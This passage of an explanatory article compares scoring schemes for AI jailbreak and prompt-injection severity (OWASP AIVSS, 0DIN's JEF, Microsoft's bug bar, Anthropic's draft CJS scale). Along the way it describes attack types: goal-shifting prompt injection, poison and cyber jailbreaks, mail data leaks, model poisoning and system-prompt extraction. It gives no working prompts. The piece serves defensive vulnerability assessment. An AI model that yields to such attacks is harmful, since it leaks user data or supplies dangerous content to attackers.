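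- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory that lasts between sessions
- ability to change identity or role
- interaction with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The total goes into two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

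The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is true. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1. The assistant's features add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. With no effective defenses, the final score is 7.1 (High). In such cases, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw won't remove most of the risk.

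This is good advice for agents, but the formula is of little use for scoring the poison jailbreak. If the chatbot gets half a point each for natural language, unpredictability, opacity and memory, the jailbreak scores 1.9. The score would be the same if the forbidden answer were merely rude, because the added points depend on the product and not on what the model wrote. The formula also has no cutoff for flaws with no impact, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 9.7 in an agent with full marks for every feature.

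AIVSS may also be less useful for ranking flaws than CVSS. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, so a team that followed this advice would have seven top priorities out of ten. The examples all assume no effective defenses, though, and real products would often score lower.

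### 0DIN's score for jailbreak techniques

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is for jailbreaks specifically. It produces a score from 0 to 10 using four fractions:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first two are the shares of tested vendors and models that the technique works on. The third is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, and fidelity measures how detailed and accurate the answers are. In the published example, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%. These contribute 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which add up to 0.695, for a score of 6.95.

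0DIN measures fidelity with standard tests that check a model's output for particular content. Most check for instructions for making dangerous substances, but one measures how much of a famous novel's opening chapter the model reproduces. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven such measures, each running from 0 to 100. Two raters using these automatic checks should get the same result for the same text, but text that contains the right details may not be a working recipe.

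A JEF score therefore mostly measures how widely a technique works and how complete the answers are. The formula has no term for the harm an answer could do, so two techniques with the same four fractions get the same score even if one produces pages of a novel and the other produces instructions for a weapon.

Breadth also matters less to a customer than to 0DIN, which compares techniques across the industry. 0DIN counts up to five vendors and 31 models. A technique that worked perfectly on every subject, but on only one of the 31 models, would score about 6.5. The other 30 are irrelevant to a company that uses only that model. 0DIN also doesn't accept a technique that works only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it considers those models too willing to break their own content policies. Those vendors' customers might reasonably want to know about the technique anyway.

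### Microsoft's severity classes

Microsoft (2023) took a simpler approach and extended its bug bar, the guide it uses to rate vulnerabilities in its own products, to cover flaws in AI. The rater identifies the type of flaw and looks up the severity listed for its security impact, without using a formula.

In a November 2024 copy of the table, Microsoft rates prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, as in the mail leak. The rating drops to Important, the next level down, if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, as in the poison jailbreak, Microsoft gives the flaw no security severity. It calls the result a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

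The same table handles some flaws in the model itself quite well. If someone poisons a model during training, Microsoft rates the flaw as Critical when the model's output affects or reaches other users, but Low when it reaches only the attacker. It rates copying a model's weights as Critical if they are confidential and Low if they are already public. It treats extracting a model's hidden instructions as out of scope, although VulnCheck assigned a CVE ID to that flaw in the REMS chat assistant.

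Microsoft's approach at least avoids giving the jailbreak a misleading score of 0.0, which would suggest that the flaw is harmless. The label "content-related issue" only means that another team has to judge it. But customers can't use the security table to compare one content-related issue with another.

### Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

After the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which tries to measure harm outside the system. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

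The rater scores four things. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools they already have. Breadth is how many offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The rater can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if, for example, a single output is extremely dangerous or no fix is likely soon.

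Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the severe 2021 flaw in the Log4j library. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it.

This seems the right question to ask about the poison jailbreak too. A recipe adds little if anyone can find it in a library, but it could add a lot if it solves a problem experts are stuck on. But Anthropic's draft doesn't cover poisons, and raters in that field would need their own baseline for what people can already do.

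People can also disagree about which baseline to use. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could reproduce what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. By that measure the capability gain was small or zero, yet the jailbreak had led to export controls. Anthropic had an interest in a low rating. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an outside organization such as OWASP run a common scale, but its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and so also has an interest in the outcome.

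### Would two raters agree?

A good test of a scoring scheme would have several people score the same jailbreaks independently and run each jailbreak many times. The worked examples from OWASP and Anthropic can't replace such a test, because the people who designed each scheme also chose the scores. But they show where raters are likely to disagree.

In its example of an assistant whose goal slowly shifts, OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant. FIRST defines that metric as participation by a person other than the attacker, so if nobody else has to take part, the value should be None. That change raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. If OWASP can depart from the CVSS specification on one of eleven metrics when applying its own scheme, busy security teams probably will too.

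The number of times a tester tries a jailbreak can change its score, even when raters agree on everything else. If a jailbreak works on 4% of tries, someone who tries it 10 times has about a one in three chance of seeing it work, while someone who tries it 100 times almost certainly will. The JEF formula counts each model as either affected or not, with no minimum success rate. In 0DIN's worked example, missing one affected model would lower the score from 6.95 to 6.3 if it were the only affected model from its vendor.

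Broad categories should be more reliable than decimal scores. OWASP is also working on a method based on SSVC, a decision tree that leads to a recommended response instead of a number. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with SSVC, partly because CVSS scores alone don't show whether attackers are using a flaw. In a decision tree for jailbreaks, the question of whether the model can act on a company's systems could come before any question about the wording of the attack.

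### Models and baselines change

A jailbreak that worked 30% of the time on one version of a model may work 4% of the time on the next. A CVSS score would hardly reflect this drop. FIRST says that Attack Complexity does not measure the number of attempts. A scorer could set Attack Requirements to Present for an attack that succeeds only some of the time, which would lower the mail leak from 8.7 to 8.2, but the score would be the same at 30% and at 4%. Anthropic's scale could reflect the improvement, because an attacker who needs many retries has more work to do.

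Differences between models are larger still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for each of the four models that FAR.AI tested. The estimate was less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and only $24 in Grok's weakest field. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Cost is easier to understand than a score out of ten, and it includes failed tries. But it only measures how hard a model is to break and leaves out what the attacker gains.

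What an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on the model's capability. The same role-play trick might get a vague answer from an old model and expert help from its successor, so a severity score for the trick alone would soon be out of date. The capability gain can also shrink, as with Log4Shell, where it fell to zero without anyone fixing the jailbreak. These are good reasons to attach a model version and a date to every score, but not to give up on scoring. Software scores also need updating when circumstances change, which is why CVSS has optional metrics for current threats.

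Two separate ratings would probably be better than a single combined one. CVSS already works for the mail leak and for a jailbroken agent that deletes a company's files. A second scale could rate how much a jailbreak helps someone harm people elsewhere. If a company averaged the two, a jailbreak with a zero for security and the top rating for outside harm would look moderate.

### Could a public score help attackers?

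A public ranking might point attackers to the best techniques. A high JEF score indicates that a technique works on many models and produces detailed answers, which is what an attacker wants to know. Attackers can also use CVSS scores to decide which software flaws are worth their time, but users can usually install a patch for those flaws.

Publishing a jailbreak's severity score reveals little if the technique stays private. The risk comes from publishing the score with a recognizable name or description, especially before the supplier has reduced the problem. On Anthropic's scale, a public technique gets full marks for discoverability, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero, so publishing the technique along with its score could raise the jailbreak's severity. Suppliers could instead send the score and suggested defenses to affected customers first, and publish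 only the score, the model version and the date until the attack is much less likely to work.
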